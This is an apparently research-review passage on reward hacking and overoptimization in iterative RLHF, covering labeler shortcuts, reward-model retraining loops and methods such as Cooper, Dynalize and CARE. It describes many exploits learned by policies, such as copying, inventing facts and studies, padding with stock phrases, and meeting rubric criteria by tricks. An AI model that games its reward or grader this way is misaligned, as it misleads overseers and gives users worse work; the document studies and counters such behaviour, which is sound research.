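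The online model copied most of its sentences whole from the source text, 71% of them on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. The only summaries they liked better were those made of the text's first three sentences.

An advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model that copied less, which had first trained on human-written summaries, did so in 11 and 20. The researchers instructed labelers to penalize information that wasn't in the source, and the instructions did not mention copying.

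But accuracy doesn't obviously explain why labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. A labeler can check whether a sentence appears in the source much faster than they can check whether a paraphrase is faithful, which requires reading the whole source.

If so, this is an early case of fresh labels reinforcing an exploit. The starting policy copied occasionally, those copies were accurate, and labelers rewarded them. The next policy copied more, labelers approved again, and each retrained reward model learned to favor copying from a larger set of examples. The later labels did not correct the exploit, though it's hard to say how much they added to it, since the first batch already favored copying.

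The 64% preference for the online model came from people in the same pool that had trained it, so it mostly shows that online collection fits the labelers' verdict H more closely. It is weaker evidence about true reward, and the researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous."

The online set-up also made the labelers harder to supervise. Scale mixed in test questions with known answers, but drew them from the starting policy's outputs, which became less similar to the outputs being labeled as training went on. By the time the statistics revealed a bad labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. On Reddit summaries, an author and a labeler chose the same summary out of four 38% of the time, according to the paper's appendix, compared with 61% for two authors and 25% for random guessing.

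A code change also introduced a bug that reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers followed their instructions and gave sexually explicit text the lowest marks, so the policy quickly learned to produce only such text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop the run.

### Better labelers and fewer refreshes, 2020

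Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same OpenAI team, responded by trying to improve the quality of the labels. Instead of collecting labels continuously, they sent large batches to the labelers and retrained on all the accumulated labels after each batch. This gave them time to check the labelers' work, since they didn't need the labels immediately for a training run in progress.

New labelers went through paid training and had to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement with the researchers, who later dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, the researchers included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human-written ones in most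 batches, and the labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

The project went through four generations of reward model. Adding up the label counts in the paper's appendix shows how slowly heavily optimized outputs entered the data:

| Generation | Comparisons | Comparisons with a summary from an RL-trained policy | Largest KL divergence among those policies |
|---|---|---|---|
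| First | 10,800 | 0 | none |
| Second | 41,900 | 0 | none |
| Third | 47,100 | 2,600 | 1.8 |
| Fourth | 64,700 | 14,700 | 19 |

The gymnastics summary with the three question marks came from a policy trained against the third-generation reward model. That reward model had been refreshed twice and trained on thousands of labels for an RL-trained policy's outputs. But the policy that produced those outputs had moved a KL divergence of only 1.8 from its starting point, while the one that wrote the gymnastics summary had moved about 250. Fresh labels protect against exploitation only near the outputs that were labeled, and this policy had moved far beyond them.

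Training stopped with the final policies at KL divergences of 14 and 18, just inside the range that the fourth generation's labels covered. Stopping there must be part of the reason their summaries were good. Even after adjusting for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The better labelers may not fully explain why the copying ended, because the new policies were also larger and started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, that starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news.

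In the 2020 work, the new, carefully trained labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and focused on the 20 where the labelers' preference was strongest. In 13 of them, the reference summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. So part of what looked like a shortcut by the 2019 labelers may have been a fair judgment of bad reference summaries.

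On Reddit, the 2019 labelers preferred a post's opening sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labelers. The researchers also filtered out low-quality posts and summaries between the two studies, so the labelers' training can't fully explain the change.

Fresh samples were still the hardest to label. Labelers and researchers agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons but only 65% when both summaries came from the same RL-trained policy. Researchers also agreed with each other about 65% of the time on those pairs, but about 95% when they could discuss a comparison first.

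### A chat assistant refreshed weekly, 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at Anthropic applied the loop to open conversation. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about whatever they liked and chose between two replies at each turn.

The researchers checked for overoptimization without buying more labels. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for optimization gave higher scores than the other. A gap like this reveals errors specific to one reward model. If the crowdworkers consistently approve something bad, both models learn to reward it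 and their scores still agree.

To fill the shortage of high-scoring examples, the researchers deployed newly trained policies to the crowdworkers for about five weeks, updating the policies roughly once a week. RL tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so they often ran several versions at once. This produced 22,000 new comparisons, all about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the new data. But the preferred assistant had also been trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test with two policies that differed only in their reward models' training data. One reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. The other was trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally among replies from the original model, from best-of-n sampling (usually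 with n = 16) and from the weekly RL-trained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

That rules out the explanation that more data is simply better. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs an earlier reward model but no retrained policy. The test supports the claim that labels on better outputs are more useful than additional labels on mediocre ones. Like the 2019 comparison, it relies on the labelers' own preferences to decide the winner.

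Even after the refresh, the final reward model also considerably overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the RL-trained policies. Much of this overestimate arose because the training prompts differed from the conversations people had, and the researchers list real errors in the reward model among the other likely causes.

Anthropic's researchers screened these crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who write well have better judgment, but later found that the crowdworkers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Much of that disagreement was probably random, because the largest reward model, trained only to predict the crowdworkers' preferences, matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

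The crowdworkers' approval of false details is the bigger problem. They were told to reward honesty, but the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. Each weekly refresh adds more labels with this mistake, which should make invented links more common, but the paper doesn't measure whether it did.

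Sometimes labelers can see a problem, but the labeling task prevents them from correcting it. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For conversations about harmful requests, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the *more* harmful reply, to explore bad behavior. The conversation then continued from that reply, so the data contained few sophisticated answers to harmful requests beyond the first turn. Training on more prompts about helpfulness partly solved the problem. The researchers planned to fix it more fully by asking for the best reply instead.

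### Llama 2 and the years since

Meta ran the loop at large scale for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, more than a million in all, on helpfulness and safety. Annotators compared replies from successively better versions of the chat model and rated how strongly they preferred the one they chose.

Over the 14 batches, the share of reply pairs that annotators rated about equally good rose sharply, while strong preferences became rarer. Meta attributes this to improvements in the model, which made it hard to choose between two good replies. This seems likely, though two replies with the same unnoticed flaw would also look equally good.

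Each later label provides less information, so the loop gets more expensive as it succeeds, even if the price of a label stays the same. If people prefer one kind of reply 70% of the time, about 25 labels are enough to distinguish that from a coin flip at two standard errors. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 400.

Some developers already avoid human labels because of their cost. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe fresh human feedback as usually infeasible for open-source groups with limited resources. Their own loop replaces people with a preference model trained on existing open datasets. The policy's outputs are new in every round, but no person looks at them, so the reward signal contains any errors the preference model makes on outputs unlike its training data.

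Meta's schedule is three years old and may not reflect current practice. Developers have other sources of fresh labels, including the user feedback behind the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of 2025. On tasks with checkable answers, labels can also come from graders that developers can retrain without asking a person.

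## Four rounds of retraining with a labeler that defines the truth

Wolf and colleagues studied several rounds of retraining with a gold reward model as the labeler instead of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. They wanted to know whether repeated retraining eliminates overoptimization, delays it, or keeps producing it in new forms.

Overoptimization shrank over the four rounds but didn't disappear. But the experiment treated the gold model's labels as the truth, so it could test only whether R̂ approaches H.

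### The simulation

The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model from the open Pythia family, fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. A reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters was trained on those preferences. The policy was then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization. Most configurations were run with eight random seeds.

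Every 300 steps, the researchers used both models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. This required about 160,000 gold scores for one seed of one configuration.

The KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that a KL divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. The policies therefore moved much further than developers would normally allow, which makes the simulation a harsh test of the reward model. For comparison, the final summarization policies of 2020 stopped at KL divergences of 14 and 18.

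In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances if the policy had restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model used to start the first round. The gold score at a given distance also improved from round to round. For most designs, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and all designs still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth.

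### What to carry from one round to the next

A developer who runs the loop has to decide what each round inherits from earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of this:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round only; all rounds; a sample from every round that keeps the dataset the size of one round |
| Reward | The latest reward model; the mean score of all reward models so far; their lowest score; one model with their averaged weights |
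| Starting policy | The supervised model; the latest policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

Keeping all the preference data worked best, followed by sampling from every round, which did slightly better than using only the latest data. This ranking was already visible in the second round, and the advantage of keeping all the data was clearest at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Making the sample cover every instruction exactly once helped only modestly.

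By round four, the full archive also holds four times as much preference data as the latest round alone, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to size. In the earlier simulation by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. That threshold may not transfer to these models, but a first round with 1,000 instructions could well have had too little data. No run collected four rounds' worth of labels on the supervised model's outputs alone, so the study doesn't show how much of the archive's advantage comes from labeling newer outputs.

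The runs that used only the latest data show the effect of fresh data more clearly. Their fourth reward model trained on as much data as their first, yet it prevented the collapse at high KL divergence, so the improvement must come from which outputs the labeler saw. This comparison had only four seeds because the researchers ran short of computing time.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* also supports keeping old data, in a toy problem where the labels are always correct. The policy picks a point in ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network learns to predict how good the point is. Over 4,000 rounds with five new samples each, the policy drifted away from the best point when the network trained on only the latest 50 samples. Using the latest 500 didn't reliably help. Keeping the full history brought the policy close to the best point. Widening the network's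 two layers from 32 units to 256 did too, so old data apparently matters less when the reward model is large enough.

Combining old reward models was less useful than combining old data. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither the mean score nor averaged weights clearly beat the latest reward model alone. The worked example suggests one reason. If three older reward models score an exploit at 1.0 and the latest, trained on the labeler's rejection of it, scores it at 0.1, the mean is 0.78, which still beats the good answer's 0.7. Taking the lowest score would remove this exploit, but it would also keep any score that one of the four models had wrongly set low for a good answer. With the 160-million-parameter models, using either the mean or the lowest score improved results a lot and came close to the full archive by round four. Both methods require running every reward model during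 policy training.

The starting policy mattered most when an earlier round had ended in overoptimization. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust option, since each new policy began without the previous one's faults. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in rounds three and four. With the same sampling method, policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round.

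Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning makes the better of a policy's samples more likely, so it has little effect once the samples are nearly identical. A corrected reward model can then give the bad output a low score, but the policy may never produce a better one to reinforce.

The blend sits between these two options. With η between 0 and 1, the weights of the next starting policy are

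start₍ₖ₊₁₎ = (1 − η) · startₖ + η · finalₖ

Setting η = 1 means continuing from the latest policy. Blending improved steadily on average, but it could not recover the seeds that had overoptimized badly. It did much better with the larger reward model, and the researchers suspect that it might match or overtake restarting if the loop ran longer. Restarting discards the progress of earlier policies along with their faults.

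### Which outputs to label

All of these designs label samples from the latest policy. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which outputs to label as a design problem too. They consider a reward that is accurate on nearly everything the starting policy writes but overrates a few rare outputs. Labeled samples of typical outputs seldom include the rare ones, so the reward looks accurate until training makes them common.

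In the paper's simplest model, the starting policy produces one of K bad outputs with total probability ε, and a label corrects only the output it belongs to. When K = 100 and ε = 1%, 7,000 labels on the starting policy's samples still leave some bad outputs uncorrected, with 95% confidence, and a policy trained hard enough will concentrate on those. About 1,500 labels are enough to find all the bad outputs if the samples come from what the paper calls the envelope. This distribution starts from a policy trained against the flawed reward and gives extra weight to outputs that policy rarely produces. A real reward model generalizes from one output to similar ones, so it should need fewer labels in either case. Still, in experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, labels on the starting policy's samples left the reward hacking in place, while labels on samples from the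 envelope reduced it.

Ordinary retraining already provides part of this benefit, because the trained policy produces the overrated outputs in large numbers. Giving rare outputs extra weight could also help recover good answers that the reward model has suppressed.

New labels may not always be necessary. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model partway through a run on the original labels, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The policy then reaches a higher final reward than one trained the standard way. The original samples must include some similar to the current policy's outputs, so an exploit unlike any of them would still require new labels.

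### Disagreements that the averages hide

Two reward models can give the same average score even when their scores for individual outputs differ widely. For example, if a policy writes a good answer nine times in ten and an exploit the tenth time, the gold model might score the good answers high and the exploits very low, while the trained reward model scatters its scores evenly around the same average. A plot of the two averages during training would show no gap.

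Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a difference in units wouldn't count. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Write a and a′ for scores of two different outputs from the trained reward model, and b and b′ for two from the gold model. Then

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

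The function k measures how similar two scores are. It equals 1 when they are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If both sets of scores come from the same distribution, all three averages match and the MMD is zero. A cluster of very low gold scores that is missing from the trained model's scores would lower the last average and raise the MMD.

Within a round, the MMD between the two distributions first fell as the policy moved toward outputs like those in the reward model's training data, then rose once the policy had moved past them. It rose fastest in the first round but also rose in every later one, even as the gap between the average scores narrowed. This fits the 2020 summarization results, where fresh labels helped only near the outputs that people had labeled.

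The MMD can also mislead, because it ignores which output received which score. If half of the outputs are good and half are exploits, the gold model might score them +1 and −1 while the trained model scores them −1 and +1. The two models would disagree about every output, but their score distributions would be identical and the MMD would be zero. A high MMD is therefore good evidence that the models disagree, but a low one is only weak evidence that they agree. In the final round, the runs that used only the latest data had a consistently low MMD but worse gold scores than the runs that kept all the data.

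### The labeler as the truth

The same gold model supplied the labels and graded the final policies, so the labeler gap was zero by construction. If the gold model overrates some kind of bad answer, a policy that learns to produce such answers appears to improve.

The gold model was also about 17 times the size of the policy and 100 times the size of the smaller reward models. Wolf and colleagues largely followed the set-up of Coste and colleagues, who explain that researchers choose a large gold model because human preferences are too complex for a small network to capture fully. That is a sensible way to imitate a reward model that can't quite learn H. But it makes the labeler far more capable than the policy, whereas the worry about unrecognized exploits concerns policies whose outputs their labelers can't properly judge.

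Proposed improvements to the retraining loop often also assume that the labeler is right. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse* adds a correction to the policy's reward. In its simplest practical form, the correction is proportional to the change in an output's score at the last retraining. If the labeler has just caught an exploit, the exploit's score has dropped, and the correction pushes the policy away from it faster. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an independent judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the standard policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. But if the labeler approves an exploit, the exploit's score stays the same or rises, so the correction is zero or a bonus.

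### Measuring a flawed labeler

A version of the experiment with a flawed labeler would need a third score, from a better-informed judge that takes no part in the training. The researchers could then separately track the prediction gap, between the reward model's score (R̂) and the labeler's (H), and the labeler gap, between H and the judge's score (R*), in every round. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a single gap with a capture index, the share of the gain in reward-model score that the gold score doesn't match. With three scores, each gap has its own share. If R̂ rises by 1.0 over a run, H by 0.9 and R* by 0.5, the prediction gap accounts for 10% of the apparent gain and the labeler gap for 40%. Successful retraining should shrink the first share, but its effect on the second is an open question.

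An average can still hide which exploits grow, so the researchers would also need to count each kind separately. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* counted exploits this way, but without retraining its reward models. Two of those models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, learned from the same pool of preferences and were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama-based model mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer.

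Sycophancy hardly changed under either reward model. Both scored answers that repeated the user's mistake about the same as answers that didn't, so training did not favor repeating it. This suggests that it matters a great deal whether a flawed labeler scores an exploit above a good answer or merely fails to penalize it. In the worked example, the unrecognized exploit came to dominate the outputs because the labeler scored it at 0.9 and the good answer at 0.7. If the labeler had scored both at 0.7, the exploit would have ended at about 1% of outputs, close to where it started.

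Researchers can partly predict these changes before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use the rule

change in a feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, R̂_new − R̂_old)

where the covariance is over the current policy's outputs to the same prompt, and κ depends on the length and strength of training. Applied to the relabeling step in the worked example, the rule predicts that the unrecognized exploit will spread even though its score stays at 0.9. The average output's score drops by 0.81, so an output whose score stays the same gains on the rest. In 54 training runs, the rule correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it made a consistent forecast, and it explained 82% of their size after 200 steps.

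It was less reliable at predicting which edit would help most. Ranking the edits by their predicted effect on the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score gave a nearly correct order over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the order had reversed for the reward models the researchers had deliberately altered, though it held for three ordinary upgrades. Stopping each round early in a study of flawed labelers could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which repair works.

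No published follow-up appears to have run the full version. The closest is probably *Alignment Tampering* by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), who planted a harmless flaw and counted how often it appeared, separately from the labeler's rankings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, for prompts containing "can you", its better answers included the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

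When two answers differed in little besides the word "AI", the labeler, GPT-4.1, chose the one without it 79% of the time. But the policy rarely produced such pairs. In 41% of the training pairs only the winning answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. The reward model learned to give higher scores to answers with the word, and after training against that reward model, the policy used the word in nearly every answer. This is still an error in R̂, because the labeler usually chooses against the word when the answers are otherwise similar.

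Hahm and colleagues then ran the loop for five rounds, keeping all the data and restarting from the initial model, the combination that did best for Wolf and colleagues. In rounds two and three the word spread as quickly as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four and much less in round five, even though the labeler hadn't started to punish it. By then most new pairs had the word in both answers, which diluted the misleading pairs from the first round. If every new pair had been like this, the share of misleading pairs would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by round five.

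The policy's answers also improved more slowly in round five, because the reward model had lost some of its ability to identify better answers along with its preference for the word. The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and flaw into the policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces links that strong.

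## Rewards updated during training from answer keys and from observed exploits

A simulation can treat a gold model as the truth, but developers training a real policy need another way to find out which of its high-scoring outputs are bad. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several recent systems instead correct the reward with an answer key on tasks that have known answers, and on other tasks with a second language model that reads the policy's outputs and describes the exploits it finds. In both cases, the reward changes while the policy trains, often every few steps.

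An answer key can expose a wrong solution that would fool any reader, but not a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. A language model can flag any problem that it detects and can put into words.

### Correcting a reward model with an answer key

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on math problems with known answers. The obvious way to compute the reward is to have a program compare the final answer with the key, but such programs are brittle. The researchers tested one called Math-Verify on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct. Of the solutions it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often failed to read answers in unexpected formats.

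A learned reward model copes better with varied formats. Theirs has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. It judged 89.4% of the benchmark's solutions correctly, against 79.9% for Math-Verify. But a policy can exploit a learned model, so Cooper uses the program to keep correcting it. For each problem in a training batch:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions.
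2. The reward model scores each one, and the policy update favors those that score above the group's average.
3. Cooper randomly picks one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts it, the assistant tries again. This is the negative example.
5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

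If these steps don't produce a valid pair, the reward model skips the problem.

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started at 54.6% on MATH500, a standard set of math problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy reached 58% and then fell below 52% around step 120, as the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The paper's results table lists the fixed-reward accuracy as 29.7%. When the reward model was updated during training, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

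But Math-Verify alone did almost as well. A policy trained directly on its verdicts reached 57.55% on MATH500 and averaged 57.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for Cooper. A Llama model showed the same half-point difference. The experiment is good evidence that an answer key can stabilize a learned reward model, but it only weakly supports the claim that developers who have the key need the learned model.

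### Negative examples that the policy didn't write

Unlike an ordinary retraining loop, Cooper never labels the policy's exploits as negative examples for the reward model. It takes only positive examples from the policy. The negatives are solutions edited by an assistant, which is a copy of the policy's starting model. Suppose an odd phrase earns the policy a high score even when the answer is wrong. Math-Verify rejects those solutions, so Cooper doesn't train the reward model on them. The reward model will stop overrating the phrase only if what it learns from the assistant's edited solutions generalizes to the policy's exploit.

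It evidently carried over well enough here. One likely reason is that the two solutions in a pair share most of their wording and layout, which makes checking the answer against the reference the surest way to tell them apart. Edited pairs like these would also have broken the link between quality and a harmless word that misled Hahm and colleagues' reward model. However, the assistant's edits may leave traces of their own, which the reward model could learn to detect instead of checking the answer.

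Cooper also depends on the policy continuing to solve problems correctly. If all 16 solutions to a problem use an exploit, Math-Verify finds no positive example, and the correction stops where it is most needed. The method therefore looks better suited to preventing an exploit from spreading than to recovering from one that has already spread.

The 96% figure also makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because half of the benchmark's solutions were correct. Math-Verify's false positive rate was 2.7%. If only one solution in ten were correct, as might happen on hard problems, the same error rates would make about 28% of the accepted solutions wrong. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance, since 204 of the 738 solutions that the program rejected on the benchmark were correct. The assistant deliberately writes wrong solutions as its negatives, so fewer of those should be mislabeled.

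The reward model's accuracy on the benchmark stayed around 89.7% throughout training, despite the updates. The frozen reward model had started at about the same accuracy and the policy still exploited it, so accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor indicator of whether a policy can find an exploit.

Cooper's strength is that its recognizer has access to the correct answer and the policy doesn't. The benchmarks that measured success also had known answers, so the reward model's scores didn't count in the evaluation. But a solution that reaches the right answer by guessing or bad reasoning can pass both the training check and the final evaluation.

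### Using checkable tasks to train a general critic

Developers have tried to use answer keys to improve rewards for tasks that lack them. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a critic that uses written criteria to rank the policy's answers to open-ended requests. During training, the developers keep updating the critic on the policy's latest outputs for tasks whose answers they can check. They intend this to improve the critic's judgment on tasks without answer keys as well.

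Some of the critic's skill at finding algebra mistakes probably transfers to open-ended requests, since careful reading helps with most tasks. But practice with algebra doesn't supply the facts needed to recognize an invented historical source. The critic is also a version of the same model as the policy, so on an open-ended request it may have no knowledge that the policy lacks.

URPO combines the policy and reward model in one system. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator in URPO, and the system still needed human preference data.

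### Penalties written from the policy's outputs

When no answer key exists, someone or something has to read the outputs. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model do this throughout training. Their method, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 outputs from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward-model scores and the current list of penalties.
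2. It looks for flaws in the outputs that scored above average for their prompt. It describes each flaw in a sentence or two, as a rule that a judge can check on a single output, and must find examples for at least two prompts.
3. A second pass discards any rule that overlaps with an existing penalty. At most one new rule joins the list.
4. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every training output against the whole list.
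5. A rule leaves the list once none of the sampled outputs break it.

The reward for an output y to a prompt x is then

R̂(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that y triggers)

The researchers, most of them at the health company Sword Health, tested this on counseling replies and short stories. The counseling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story model from readers' preferences. In both cases the policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which trained for 200 steps on 512 outputs each. Outside benchmarks then measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counseling and 0 to 100 for stories:

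| Reward | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the policies earned higher reward-model scores while their benchmark scores fell, the usual pattern of overoptimization. Quality peaked higher and fell less with penalties.

Most of the exploits were bad habits. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces for stories that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59% by the end.

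A single "Okay" is harmless, as a single goblin was in the OpenAI case. But GLM 5.2 receives 32 outputs together, so it can detect repetition that a labeler grading one reply at a time would miss. This extra information is an advantage separate from the model's ability.

### Exploits that escaped the penalties

Dynalize can't penalize a habit until it is common enough to notice. Replies beginning with "Okay" at first spread just as they had in training without penalties, and declined only after a rule penalized them.

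The sampling roughly determines how common an exploit must be before this method is likely to catch it. If an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, regardless of the prompt, a sample of 32 contains it for at least two prompts about 47% of the time. At 1%, the chance is only about 4% per inspection. It is safe to leave a habit that makes replies tiresome until it reaches 5%, but dangerous advice in 1% of replies may need correcting sooner, and this method could easily miss it for a while.

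Several exploits also persisted after penalties targeted them. The most common in counseling were telling patients what they had supposedly realized, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler. All three became much rarer but continued at low rates until the end of training. Held-out replies still triggered up to two penalties on average, compared with more than four without Dynalize. In one of the paper's sample replies from the end of training, the counselor still asks several questions at once, first what an episode of irritation looked like and then what the patient did, said or felt.

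The size of the penalty may partly explain this. A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 still increases the total reward after one 0.5 penalty. Average scores for stories were above 10, so a 0.5 deduction could be quite small compared with the gain from an exploit.

Five of the 20 counseling rules penalize unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or an exercise works. GLM 5.2 added them at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, in slightly different terms each time. The policy may have kept finding versions that the existing rules didn't quite cover, or the overlap check may have failed to flag the new rules as near-copies. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, the penalties were partly teaching the policy how to phrase the exploit.

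### Who judged the counseling

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and graded the results, so a policy that avoids everything GLM 5.2 penalizes should score well. To check for this bias, Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade the same counseling conversations. Both also scored the penalized policy higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. This mostly resolves the concern for counseling, but the researchers didn't repeat the check for stories.

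On the benchmark's separate scores, the penalized policy gained 1.14 points for natural, unformulaic communication but only 0.19 for clinical accuracy and competence. This is about what one would expect, since the penalties mostly target padding and stock phrases. The results are therefore much better evidence about style than about whether the counseling was sound. Language models gave all the scores, and the psychologists' judgments entered only through the reward model that was being exploited.

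### Retraining on the exploits that Dynalize found

Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the exploits. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the counseling run. In each, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored high on the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the original 30,000 or so comparisons, trained a new reward model and started again.

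The new policy exploited the new reward model too. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept climbing. The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on the test set and the old one 78.48%, so, as with Cooper, test-set accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Applying Dynalize to this second run produced 15 penalties, which the researchers call "mostly different" from the original ones. Several clearly resemble the originals, though, including those for asking multiple questions at once, restating what the patient just said, and explaining the clinical rationale. So the retraining had not fully removed even the exploits it targeted.

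Other rules in the second list were new, including one against replies that are *too short*, such as ending a conversation with just "Night." Most of the original rules had penalized length of some kind, and the retrained reward model had apparently learned to favor short replies too strongly. This is the reverse of the length example that Gao and colleagues gave.

The researchers' method of choosing preferred replies could also have made the problem worse. They took replies that the original reward model had scored highly and removed those with known exploits. Any exploit that GLM 5.2 had missed could stay in the preferred set, where training would raise its score.

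The experiment shows that a list of known exploits and thousands of examples of them aren't enough to make a reward model safe to optimize against for another 200 steps. The reward model was retrained only once, so the result doesn't rule out repeated retraining. Wolf and colleagues saw most of their improvement over about three rounds.

Baldo and colleagues also tested training on conversations of up to four policy replies, so that the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies and might penalize the repetition. Quality still rose and fell, and GLM 5.2 found some of the same exploits.

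### Giving the recognizer a reference answer

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned reward model with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria specific to each prompt. The reward is the share of criteria that a judge marks as met. A policy can exploit a rubric by meeting its criteria in an unintended way. In one of the paper's examples, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the policy wrote Python code, which met the rubric's criterion that the output be a script.

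CARE repairs such rubrics during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer for every prompt, and two stronger models check it. At each step, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge compares the policy's highest-scoring output with the reference. If the output meets a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. Breaking one of these new criteria cuts the reward to zero, whereas under Dynalize gains elsewhere could make up for the violation. If the judge finds no exploit, it adds or sharpens a criterion based on the biggest difference in quality between the two answers.

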